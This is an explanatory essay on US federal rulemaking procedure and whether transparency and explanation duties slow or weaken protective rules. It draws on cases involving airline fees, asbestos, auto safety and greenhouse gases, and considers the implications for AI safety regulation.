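# Could transparency and explanation requirements slow AI safety regulation or be turned against it?

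## How a US agency makes a rule, and who must explain what to whom

Most of the binding detail in US regulation comes from federal agencies. Congress passes a statute in general terms and authorizes an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Transportation, to write rules under it. A valid rule (also called a regulation) binds people and courts just as a statute does. Because the officials who write rules are not elected, Congress, presidents and judges have required agencies to announce what they plan, take objections, give reasons and show their evidence. These steps take time, and a company that opposes a rule can make them take longer. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s over how much these steps slow protective rules, and the argument now extends to AI safety regulation.

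### From a statute to a final rule

The basic procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946. Section 553, less than a page long in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule, let interested people send in "written data, views, or arguments", consider them, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice and comment. Interpretive rules and general policy statements are exempt, though they generally lack the force of law, and an agency can skip the procedure for "good cause", as in an emergency.

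A recent airline rule on baggage fees went through every stage, including defeat in court. A safety rule would normally follow the same process. Judge Haynes (2025) set out the airline rule's history in *Airlines for America v. Department of Transportation*, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case.

The substance of the statute behind the rule dates from 1958. It allows the Secretary of Transportation to order an airline to stop "an unfair or deceptive practice", and it contains nothing about baggage. The airlines later argued that the statute permitted only case-by-case orders. The court disagreed because the department and its predecessor had issued rules under these words since 1960. In October 2022 the department proposed that airlines show the price of extras, such as checking a bag or canceling a flight, on the first page of search results.

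A proposal of this size goes to the White House before the public sees it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the President's budget office, reviews "significant" rules, roughly those that have an economic effect of $100 million or more or raise novel legal or policy issues. According to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025), from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program (EELP), OIRA reviews both the proposal and the final rule, and each review normally ends within 90 days.

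The APA does not require OIRA review. Ronald Reagan established it by executive order in 1981, and Bill Clinton's 1993 order still governs it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, OIRA checks both the quality of the agency's cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the President's policy preferences. In June 2026, the Supreme Court further increased presidential control over agencies by striking down most of the limits that had protected the independence of regulatory agencies, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*.

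In its first cost-benefit analysis, the department said it was "not possible" to quantify whether the benefits would exceed the costs. As an illustration, it estimated that if 1 percent of passengers already compared prices with fees included, and the rule saved each of them two minutes, the saving would be $4.9 million a year, or 73 cents a passenger. The airlines' trade association replied with a consultant's study that estimated a net cost of $33.7 billion. The consultant also argued that the display would be irrelevant to 80 percent of passengers, because only 20 percent pay for a first checked bag. The comment period closed in April 2023.

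The APA requires an agency only to consider such comments, but according to EELP, courts require a written response to every "significant" comment and have never settled on one test of significance. One appeals court counts a comment as significant if it raises a relevant point that would require changing the rule if adopted. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer a single concern about what would happen to the rule if it applied in only some states. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the concern likely merited no response.

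The Department of Transportation issued its final rule on April 30, 2024. Airlines had to show fees for bags and for changing or canceling a booking when they first quoted a fare, and could not just link to them. They also had to give "useable, current, and accurate information" about these fees to the ticket sellers that had to display them (Department of Transportation, 2024). Because this was a "major" rule, Congress had a period in which it could cancel the rule by a resolution that the President signs. *Department of Transportation, Office of the Secretary*, a report to Congress from its audit agency, GAO, recorded an effective date of July 1.

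The department published a new cost-benefit analysis with the final rule. It estimated net benefits of between $30.3 million and $254 million a year, with a 53 percent chance that they would be positive. The result depended on one number, the share of passengers who care about fees when they search for a fare. The department used 61 percent, from the airlines' own survey, for the high estimate and 46 percent, from a study of students by Nicholas Rupp, for the low one. Rupp's study was dated December 15, 2023, eight months after comments closed, so the airlines had no chance to criticize it during the rulemaking.

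### What a court can do with a rule that fails

The airlines sued ten days after publication. Section 706 of the APA (*Scope of review*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) requires a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", outside the agency's statutory authority, contrary to the Constitution, or "without observance of procedure required by law". In 1946, a rule passed the arbitrariness test if a judge could imagine facts that would justify it. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (Shapiro and Murphy, 2016) explains that under the modern test, called hard look review, the agency must have had an adequate justification when it adopted the rule and cannot supply a better one afterwards.

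A court has several remedies for a defective rule:

- A **stay** suspends the rule while the lawsuit runs.
- **Vacatur** cancels it. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) contrasts this with an injunction, which orders particular people to do or stop doing something. Vacatur strips the rule itself of legal effect, on the traditional view for everyone and not just for whoever sued.
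- **Remand without vacatur** sends the rule back to the agency for repair while it stays in force. Lower courts use this remedy in limited circumstances, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

All of these happened to the fee rule in turn. In July 2024, four weeks after the effective date, the Fifth Circuit stayed it. In January 2025 a panel of three judges held that the department had the power to make such rules but had broken the APA by basing its estimate on Rupp's study without letting anyone comment on it. The panel sent the rule back without vacating it, which usually leaves a rule in force while the agency fixes it, but the panel also kept the stay, so the rule remained suspended. In *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026), the full court of seventeen judges vacated the rule and called vacatur the APA's "default" remedy. The department, by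 then under a new administration, conceded the violation, agreed to vacatur, and said it would redesign or rescind the rule. It has since restored the 2011 standards.

The airlines' complaint had merit. Haynes called the department's estimate "somewhat imprecise, to put it mildly", and the department had applied a finding about students to all airline passengers. The department could have fixed the problem by publishing the study early in 2024 and taking comments on it for a month or two, and the panel's remand would have let it do the same a year later. The rule failed because the lawsuit outlasted the administration that supported it. This is a single case about a consumer rule, but it illustrates how a delay that looks modest can defeat a rule.

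Courts' power to vacate rules is now in dispute. The Justice Department has argued for some years that a court may only disregard an unlawful rule as it applies to the parties who sued. In a petition of October 14, 2026, listed in Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association* (2026), the government asks the Supreme Court whether the APA authorizes universal vacatur at all. If the government wins, a company that successfully challenges a rule might be freed from it while its competitors remain bound.

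### Three duties and two bearers

Critics and defenders of these procedures often use "transparency" for several duties that work differently. A *reason-giving duty* requires explaining a decision and answering objections to it. A *data-quality duty* requires information to meet set standards, and often lets outsiders demand corrections. The main American example is the Information Quality Act, under which agencies follow guidelines for the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of their information (statute quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank). A *disclosure duty* requires publishing information or handing it over.

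These duties usually come up as burdens on agencies, but each has a counterpart that falls on firms.

| Duty | On the agency | On the regulated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-giving | Section 553 of the APA: issue a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose | Equal Credit Opportunity Act: a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific reasons, at least on request |
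| Data-quality | Information Quality Act: meet published standards for information, and consider requests to correct it | 2024 airline fee rule (since vacated): give ticket sellers "useable, current, and accurate" fee information |
| Disclosure | Court decisions under the APA: reveal the data behind a proposed rule in time for comment | 2024 airline fee rule (since vacated): show bag and change fees with the first fare quoted |

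The effect of a transparency or explanation duty depends on who bears it. A duty on a firm is itself the regulation, and the firm pays to comply, whereas a duty on the agency is a condition on regulating, and a breach gives the firm grounds to sue. In the case of the fee rule, the department broke its own disclosure duty over one study, and as a result the airlines escaped the disclosure duty the rule would have placed on them.

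### Ossification and weaponizing

The law professor Thomas McGarity coined the phrase "the ossification of the rulemaking process" in 1992. *Ossification* is the claim that accumulated procedural duties make agencies slow to issue rules, or lead them to avoid rulemaking and set policy by other means, such as guidance that needs no notice and comment. The evidence for this causal claim is disputed.

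To *weaponize* a duty is to use it to delay or defeat a rule rather than to improve it. Agencies could slow down out of caution even if no company acted in bad faith, and a company could use procedure to defeat one rule while the average rule still finished on time. Shapiro and Murphy do link delay to weaponization. They argue that hard look review gives regulated parties a reason to bloat the record with comments and then sue over relatively trivial gaps in the agency's answers.

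Weaponizing is hard to identify because a self-interested objection may still be correct. The airlines wanted the fee rule gone, but they also had a fair point about the study. Groups outside industry use the tactic too. An agency must generally follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to issue one. During the first Trump administration, as the Cato Institute recounts, environmental groups repeatedly persuaded courts to block delays of existing rules because agencies had skipped notice and comment.

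### Where a risk assessment enters

A *regulator's risk assessment* is a public body's written judgment of how likely and how severe a harm is, which it uses to support a rule or an order. The fee rule needed none because it concerned money and search time. Before proposing a limit on workers' exposure to a toxic chemical, however, an agency would estimate how many workers fall ill at various exposure levels. Some statutes also require a *finding*, a factual conclusion that the agency must reach, usually in writing, before it may act, and the assessment supplies the grounds for it. The agency also uses the assessment to estimate benefits in the cost-benefit analysis that OIRA reads. Commenters criticize the assessment, the agency revises it for the final rule, and the court reviews it as part of the record.

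When an agency revises a proposed rule, the courts let it add new data after comments close if the data only confirm or extend what the public has already seen. But the agency must generally seek comment on a new study that becomes critical to the rule. Haynes contrasted the Rupp study with a case from the 1980s in which companies complained that a commercial database was out of date, and the EPA was allowed to switch to newer data from the same supplier without another round of comment. Seeking comment again is a small burden for a chemical with decades of research behind it, but it could be a large one where the important evidence is a few months old.

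AI is such a field. So far, AI safety laws and bills rely largely on disclosure by *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Such laws put the duty on the firm, and a legislature can write them without asking an agency to prove anything first. Some bills would go further and give an agency power to make rules. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a federal agency with that power would owe the public everything in the agency column of the table. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI's abilities advance faster than the evidence of their effects, which would make it harder for the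 agency to build its case. The regulated firms are often best placed to produce that evidence.

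## The case that explanation duties slow protective rules

Scholars who argue that rulemaking has ossified say that only some rules are slow. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, law professor Richard Pierce (2012) concedes that notice and comment works quickly and cheaply for most of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year. He locates the problem in the hundred or so that have large economic effects and raise serious controversy. Thomas McGarity (2013) similarly told a Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, that the process works reasonably well even for many "major" rules. He said it fails where the stakes are especially high, where the agency is starting or greatly expanding a program, or where the rule could set an expensive precedent. A first binding federal rule on frontier AI would meet all of these conditions.

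The claim is strong for rules of this kind. McGarity told the senators that agencies miss statutory deadlines and give up on goals that Congress set, and he called the process "broken". Pierce blames the courts first, and Congress and the White House second. McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) had already warned that so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews weighed on rulemaking that its advantage over deciding case by case was no longer obvious. McGarity credits the word "ossification" to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA.

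### From one page to several hundred

In January 1971 EPA proposed the first national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. It issued the final standards three months later with a one-page explanation. In 1972 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a major asbestos rule in six months. Shapiro and Murphy treat these two rules as the end of an era. Today the "concise general statement" that accompanies a controversial rule often runs to hundreds of pages, although the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) still describes the requirement in the same words. Judges expanded the requirement through a series of decisions, each of which had a sensible reason behind it.

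In 1946, judges applied the lenient test from *Pacific States Box & Basket v. White* (1935), a dispute over standard containers for berries. Under that test, a government lawyer could defend a rule with facts first presented in court, even if the agency had not considered them.

Courts already applied a stricter principle to individual agency orders. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Court held that judges may uphold an order only on the grounds the agency relied on. Judges who supplied a better reason would be making a choice that Congress gave to the agency, which might have chosen differently had it known that its first reason was bad. *Chenery* concerned a single order, which the agency had explained in a long opinion after a formal proceeding, and for about three decades courts did not extend its principle to rules made by notice and comment.

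Two decisions in the late 1960s made an agency's statement more important in court. *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967) let companies challenge most rules before an agency had enforced them against anyone. Judges in these challenges had no facts or witnesses from an enforcement case, so they reviewed the agency's statement instead. The next year the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to rules, warned agencies not to read "concise" and "general" too literally. The statement had to show which major issues the comments had raised and why the agency had answered them as it did.

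The D.C. Circuit then added a duty to disclose in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about EPA's pollution limits for new cement plants. The court required the agency to reveal test results and other critical data in time for outsiders to criticize them, and to respond to material comments. Half a century later, a court struck down the airline fee rule under this line of cases.

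During the 1970s the courts also applied *Chenery* to rules. In a 1977 case, an agency had issued a rule on actuaries' qualifications without publishing an explanation, and instead attached one to its court papers. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider that explanation. The judges reasoned that if agencies could explain their rules afterwards, they would have no practical reason to obey the statute and explain them at the time.

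The Supreme Court endorsed the whole approach in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had canceled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, after concluding that most manufacturers would install belts that drivers could simply detach. All nine justices found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, which would save about 10,000 lives a year according to its own records. Five of them also faulted the agency for not discussing the possibility that people who found themselves already buckled in might not bother to unbuckle. The other four thought this objection too weak to invalidate the cancellation.

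*State Farm* gave courts a list of ways in which a rule can fail, among them that the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The list does not specify how important an aspect must be, and the justices split five to four over whether the agency had adequately considered the role of inertia in seat belt use. The decision also struck down a deregulating administration's repeal of a safety rule, so hard look review does not always favor industry. It makes any change of policy harder to defend, which helps opponents of regulation where no rule yet exists.

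In 1978 the Supreme Court forbade lower courts to invent extra hearings for rulemaking, and Pierce and his colleagues had hoped it would reject hard look review too. He recalls that most scholars in the field were "surprised and dismayed" when the Court let that review stand. He thinks it does much the same damage as the hearings did.

### Why agencies overprepare and opponents overobject

Together these decisions favor a rule's opponents over the agency. The agency must disclose material that opponents can attack, and it must answer their attacks. Under *Chenery*, it must finish those answers by the day it publishes the rule, and a court may fault any one of them years later.

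An agency in this position writes for the most hostile reader it can imagine. McGarity (1992), quoted in Seidenfeld's *Bending the Rules* (1999), called preparing for the worst case "extremely resource-intensive and time-consuming". Even that preparation may not be enough. Shapiro and Murphy give the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reported spending 21,000 staff hours and $2.2 million on one rule, including replies to 600 comments. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because it found the explanation inadequate.

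Opponents have the opposite incentive, because each objection costs them a consultant's fee and adds another chance that the agency will miss something. McGarity described companies hiring lawyers and consultants to launch "blunderbuss" attacks on every detail of a rule's legal and technical basis. The agency cannot safely ignore any of them, since a court might send back the entire rule over that one point. Even a company that sincerely believes a rule is mistaken has this reason to keep adding objections.

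Disclosure requirements can also make rulemaking less open. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, because the public cannot comment on a rule it has not seen. An agency that changes its rule substantially in response to comments may therefore have to hold a new comment period. Agencies avoid this by settling the main questions before they publish a proposal, often after private talks with the companies affected, so the public comments too late to inform those decisions.

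These complaints also come from within government. In Recommendation 93-4, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, said that judicial review had led agencies to take defensive measures. It credited hard look review with promoting reasoned decisions but urged courts not to demand more justification than necessary.

In 1852 Congress responded to a run of deadly steamboat explosions by creating a board of inspectors with power to make rules about boilers and the people who ran them. The board had to state its reasons for each action, but no federal court could review what it did. Pierce, drawing on the historian and lawyer Jerry Mashaw, reports that within five years the board had taken the actions needed to reduce the explosions, so the duty to give reasons did not prevent quick regulation. One nineteenth-century board is weak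 evidence about modern agencies, and Pierce admits that studies of high-stakes rules have mostly looked at one or a few at a time. But the example fits the incentive argument, which attributes delay to the threat of losing a rule in court rather than to the work of writing reasons.

### What agencies do instead: the case of auto safety

If rules become too burdensome to issue, agencies can make policy by other means or stop making it. McGarity observed both. OSHA set standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene and cotton dust in its early years, then slowed in the 1980s and 1990s, and issued no significant workplace health standard under George W. Bush. Other agencies turned to guidance and technical manuals. Some issued "interim final" rules, which take effect before anyone can comment and which an agency may never replace. The Federal Trade Commission made policy mainly through individual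 enforcement cases. An agency using any of these alternatives explains less, and to fewer people, than it would in an ordinary rulemaking, so McGarity's complaint is partly about lost transparency.

NHTSA is the best-known example. Congress created it in 1966 to push car manufacturers into adopting safety technology they would not have adopted on their own, and until 1974 the agency mostly wrote standards for new cars. Companies challenged these standards before they took effect, and the agency suffered what *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) calls "devastating losses". Recalls fared much better. A rule has to predict how a technology will perform in millions of cars, and opponents can dispute every prediction. For a recall, the agency has to prove only that a model already on the road has a defect. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped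 making rules and was recalling cars instead. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) blamed this shift on the legal environment rather than on pressure from car companies.

The shift from rules to recalls mattered because, as Mashaw and Harfst find, recalls have no demonstrable systemic effect on safety. They also think the long delay over airbags may have cost lives. Since about 2000 the agency has returned to writing rules, but most require equipment that manufacturers were already installing, so companies have little reason to sue and the rules may do little to improve safety. For automated vehicles the agency has preferred policy statements, which it describes as non-binding but might enforce through recalls.

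The evidence is weaker on what caused the shift. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who testified at the same 2013 hearing as McGarity, noted that people who make general claims of ossification cite this case study more than anything else, and he disputed its account of falling rules and rising recalls. Mashaw and Harfst themselves now say the "ice age" of rulemaking, from about 1987 to 2002, had far more causes than were needed to produce it. White House review delayed the agency's proposals, and presidents appointed leaders with little interest in its mission. Representative John Dingell offered at a 1983 hearing to let someone else write a law's substance, so long as "you let me write the procedure, and I'll screw you every time." He used his control of a key House committee to stop attempts to revive rulemaking.

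The courts probably did push NHTSA away from ambitious rules in the 1970s. But they are not solely to blame for the next fifteen years, because the officials in charge of the agency would not have supported such rules even if judges had been more favorable.

### Asbestos, 1979 to 2026

The defeat of the asbestos ban is the most famous in the literature, and its causes are easier to separate because the court gave its reasons and Congress later changed the law.

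EPA began work on its asbestos rule in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which lets it restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk". An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1986 EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure and proposed options ranging from warning labels to a complete ban over ten years. It spent two more years updating its data, taking comments and letting opponents cross-examine its witnesses. The final rule of July 1989 would have ended about 94 percent of asbestos products in three stages, according to *A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis* (Wecker, 1994). EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which works out at roughly $2 million to $5 million a life.

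EPA spent much of this decade on duties that Congress had written into TSCA. The statute required it to publish its conclusions about health effects and human exposure, to consider the effect on the national economy, and to allow cross-examination on disputed facts. OSHA had completed its 1972 rule on the same mineral in six months. But EPA's process could be expected to take longer, because OSHA was regulating exposure at work, while EPA meant to end nearly all use of the mineral.

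Companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban, partly because of a disclosure failure. EPA had waited until the hearings were over to reveal that it would estimate the benefits of some bans from "analogous exposure" data. These estimates made up the bulk of the analysis for some products, and nobody outside the agency had been able to criticize them. The judges noted that most of the companies' procedural complaints lacked merit and belonged to a "protest everything" approach. The case illustrates the incentive argument, because one objection succeeded even though most failed, but the successful objection was a good one. The same court found much the same disclosure failure in the airline fee rule in 2025.

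The court's other main ground was the statute's cost test. Under TSCA, EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would adequately protect people. The court read this to mean that EPA had to weigh the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the mildest, before resorting to a ban. EPA had not done so. The companies had also argued that substitutes for asbestos might be dangerous, and according to AIA/NA, an asbestos industry association, the court agreed.

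These faults needed very different repairs. EPA could have fixed the late disclosure with another round of comments, and the court told it to take comments on the estimates if it tried again. To meet the cost test, EPA would have had to analyze every less burdensome measure separately for every product. The judges also applied a stricter standard than the APA's usual one, because TSCA requires "substantial evidence" for such rules. Congress had chosen both the cost test and the standard of proof, although the court read the cost test strictly.

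Rothschild (2024) notes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that after 1991 EPA never again sought to use this power to prohibit a chemical, and that the law was long considered a dead letter. Bans on five types of asbestos product, such as flooring felt, and on new uses of asbestos survived the ruling. Wecker adds that American asbestos consumption had been dropping steeply since the early 1970s and that the overturned ban probably hastened the switch to substitutes, so it may have done about as much good as a valid one. On that view, the larger loss was that EPA left other toxic chemicals alone.

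Congress took 25 years to fix the statute. Its 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement, set deadlines, and told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though the agency must still consider cost when choosing the restriction. Robert Sussman, a lawyer for the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, says in the group's *Tracing the Path to Progress* that Congress strengthened EPA's authority precisely so that it could ban asbestos. EPA issued its new ban in March 2024, nearly eight years after the amendments. The rule covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of raw asbestos known to enter the country, but not the asbestos already in buildings.

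Politics caused the next delay. In 2025, under a new administration, EPA said it would reconsider the ban in a process that might take thirty months, and the National Law Review reported that the Fifth Circuit paused the lawsuits in the meantime. Industry briefs still relied on the 1991 ruling, according to *asbestos ban under fire* (2025), although Congress had removed the wording that ruling depended on. By June 2026 the pause had ended, and a Justice Department lawyer was defending the rule before the Fifth Circuit. She told the judges that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see when it could ever ban a chemical, according to ADAO (2026).

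No judge decided whether EPA had explained its asbestos ban well enough. In May, the chemical industry dropped its challenge to EPA's risk evaluation because the affected companies were already complying (Bloomberg Law, *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit*, 2026). On November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the remaining challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), including those by unions and health groups that wanted a stricter rule. No challenger had shown standing, meaning an injury of its own that the court could remedy. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal.

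The outcome might have been different. Two months earlier, the same court had vacated another chemical rule, EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride. The rule prohibited 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. The court rejected both its legal and its evidentiary basis (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). It also canceled the risk finding behind the rule (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*), so EPA cannot base a milder rule on the old assessment. The 2016 reform removed one obstacle, but courts still review the evidence closely.

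Explanation duties therefore account for less of the delay in regulating asbestos than the case's fame suggests. They prolonged the decade of work before the 1989 rule and supplied one of the grounds for the rule's defeat in court. The cost test caused more of the delay, because it made a second attempt look hopeless for 25 years. Elected officials were also responsible. Congress left the test in place until 2016, and the administration that took office in 2025 held up a finished rule.

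### What the Supreme Court has changed since 2024

Four recent Supreme Court decisions alter how much an agency must explain, and three of them add to the work.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide the meaning themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's view if its reasoning is thorough and consistent over time. An agency's legal explanation therefore has to persuade them, whereas before it only had to be reasonable. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, found that agencies responded by discussing at greater length the earlier rules they had made under the same power. Revesz ran OIRA from 2023 to 2025, so he helped oversee the strategy he describes. The strategy can work. Judges on the Fifth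 Circuit were persuaded by past rules that the Department of Transportation had authority over baggage fees. An agency writing its first AI rule would have few such precedents to cite.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because EPA had poorly answered one concern. EPA had written the rule for 23 states, and separate court orders then freed 12 of them from it. In the majority's view, EPA had not explained why the same measures would still be cost-effective for the remaining states. Revesz argues that EPA had explained this and that the Court dismissed the explanation. Either way, agencies now have reason to justify both the rule they issue and whatever parts of it might survive litigation. They increasingly write that each part of a rule can stand alone, and explain why.

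*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) held that the time limit for suing under the APA, generally six years, starts when a rule injures the company that sues, not when the agency publishes the rule. A company founded next year can therefore challenge a rule from the 1990s. As Revesz notes, the decision did not change the standard of review. But under *Chenery*, the agency must defend the old rule with the reasons it recorded at the time, which may have satisfied courts then but may not now.

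In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court sided with the agency. A federal board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah after preparing an environmental study of some 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the study for not covering enough of the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of such studies. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion made the ossification argument without using the term, blaming intrusive review for ever longer studies as agencies try to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the decision interprets the National Environmental Policy Act, which governs environmental studies, not the explanation of rules in general. It helps an agency that approves a railway, but one that limits pollution still faces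 the kind of scrutiny applied in *Ohio v. EPA*.

These added demands put rules at greater risk, because a new Congress or administration can undo a rule that comes out late. Revesz says the Biden administration pushed agencies to finish important rules by the spring of 2024 to protect them from the next Congress. The chrysotile ban, the airline fee rule and the methylene chloride rule all came out within six weeks of one another that spring. Two and a half years later, only the chrysotile ban is still in force.

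## The case for keeping explanation duties strict

The companies that defeated the first asbestos ban and the airline fee rule were protecting their profits, but each time they also showed that the agency had used estimates nobody outside it had been able to check. People who want to keep explanation duties strict start from cases like these. Some value the duties as a check on officials, whether those officials want more rules or fewer. Others think agencies regulate too easily and would add to the duties.

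### Reasons as a check on power

Jerry Mashaw, whose history of auto safety did much to spread the ossification claim, is also a leading defender of reason-giving. He argues that officials who don't have to justify their commands treat people as mere objects of power rather than as people able to judge those commands.

The duty also brings mistakes to light. Seidenfeld (1997), in *Demystifying Deossification*, accepts that analysis requirements burden agencies, but some of the examples can also be read as supporting the requirements. One court sent back a Forest Service logging plan because the agency had never considered changing its timber contracts. Another stopped construction of a post office because the agency's own study had found the building totally out of character with its surroundings. Each study gave judges material to use against the agency, and opponents of the post office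 would say that agencies should have to write studies for that reason.

Agencies that want to remove rules have the same reasons to hide bad news as agencies that want to add them. In the first Trump administration, the Labor Department proposed to repeal a rule against making service workers pool their tips. According to the Cato Institute, the department reportedly left its estimate of the costs and benefits out of the public record, presumably because it showed that employers would gain and workers would lose. Groups that usually dislike cost-benefit analysis demanded that the department release the estimate, while the method's usual supporters kept quiet.

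People have changed sides in this way since before the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In 1940 opponents of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal pushed a bill through Congress to restrict agencies, and Roosevelt vetoed it. A few years later New Dealers began to fear that Harry Truman would lose the next election, and the compromise that followed became the APA. The Cato article infers that most people judge a procedure by whose plans it blocks at the time. It recommends asking instead whether the procedure brings in useful information or improves decisions.

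### Whether the duties bind deregulators

If the accountability argument is right, explanation duties should restrain an administration that wants fewer rules. They did in *State Farm*, where the Supreme Court rejected a deregulating administration's repeal of the airbag and seat belt requirement. Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, finds that the restraint depends on the method the administration uses. Repealing a rule is hardest, because the agency has to overcome the evidence its predecessor gathered to justify having a rule. Weakening a rule is easier, since judges accept that more than one version can be reasonable. Declining to write new rules is easiest. People can petition for a rule, but courts defer almost completely to an agency that refuses or says it has other priorities.

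Shapiro thinks the first Trump administration was the first to use inaction across the whole government. Its 2017 agenda listed 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones. Under Reagan, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued no new health standards for five years. Shapiro wants courts to demand detailed reasons for inaction too, because Congress creates protective agencies expecting them to act.

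A new administration can also avoid explaining a repeal if companies have already sued over the rule, because it can agree with them in court. The airline fee rule ended this way, so the Department of Transportation did not first have to explain why passengers would be better off without it.

Judges press agencies even when they act openly. EPA postponed the deadlines for oil and gas companies to start cutting methane pollution, and environmental groups sued. At a hearing, the D.C. Circuit seemed doubtful that EPA had acted properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

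### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The largest test so far is EPA's repeal of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding triggers a duty to regulate, because section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act says that EPA "shall" set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to air pollution that may endanger health or welfare. EPA had tried to avoid that duty in 2003 by denying a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, partly because it thought regulation would be ineffective and unwise. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that these reasons were unrelated to the question in the statute. EPA could decline only by finding that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or by giving a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide.

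In August 2025 EPA proposed to repeal the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over the problem. It also argued that the science was too uncertain, relying on a report by the Climate Working Group, five scientists whom the Energy Secretary had chosen.

The scientific argument did not survive the next six months. Two environmental groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires outside advisory groups to meet openly and publish their records. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records that a judge ruled against the government in September and that the Energy Department released the working group's papers in January 2026. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that, according to emails, the department had asked its five members to supply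 EPA with a scientific record for the repeal. Critics also submitted many comments on the proposed rule. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in a 135-page report that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. In a footnote to the final rule, EPA said it would not rely on the working group "in light of concerns raised by some commenters".

The duties also required EPA to publish its cost estimates, which readers could not otherwise have compared. President Trump said the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion. As Guillén and Chemnick point out, a table in EPA's own analysis showed that the repeal would also add almost $1.5 trillion in costs through 2055, mostly for fuel and repairs, and the table left out any harm to the climate or to health. Under other assumptions in the same analysis, such as cheaper fuel, the repeal would produce a net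 saving.

People who want the standards back have gained nothing more. EPA went from proposal to final rule in less than seven months, and the repeal has been in force since April 20, 2026. EPA based its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) on the claim that section 202(a) covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure. EPA also argued that standards would be futile, because ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change temperatures and sea levels by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

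Switching to purely legal arguments helped EPA in two ways. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so less depends on the quality of the agency's evidence. A legal victory would also last longer. The Harvard program notes that if courts agree that EPA lacks authority, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act at all. The scientific rationale that commenters defeated would have been the easiest for a later administration to reverse, because it could have reviewed the science and made the finding again.

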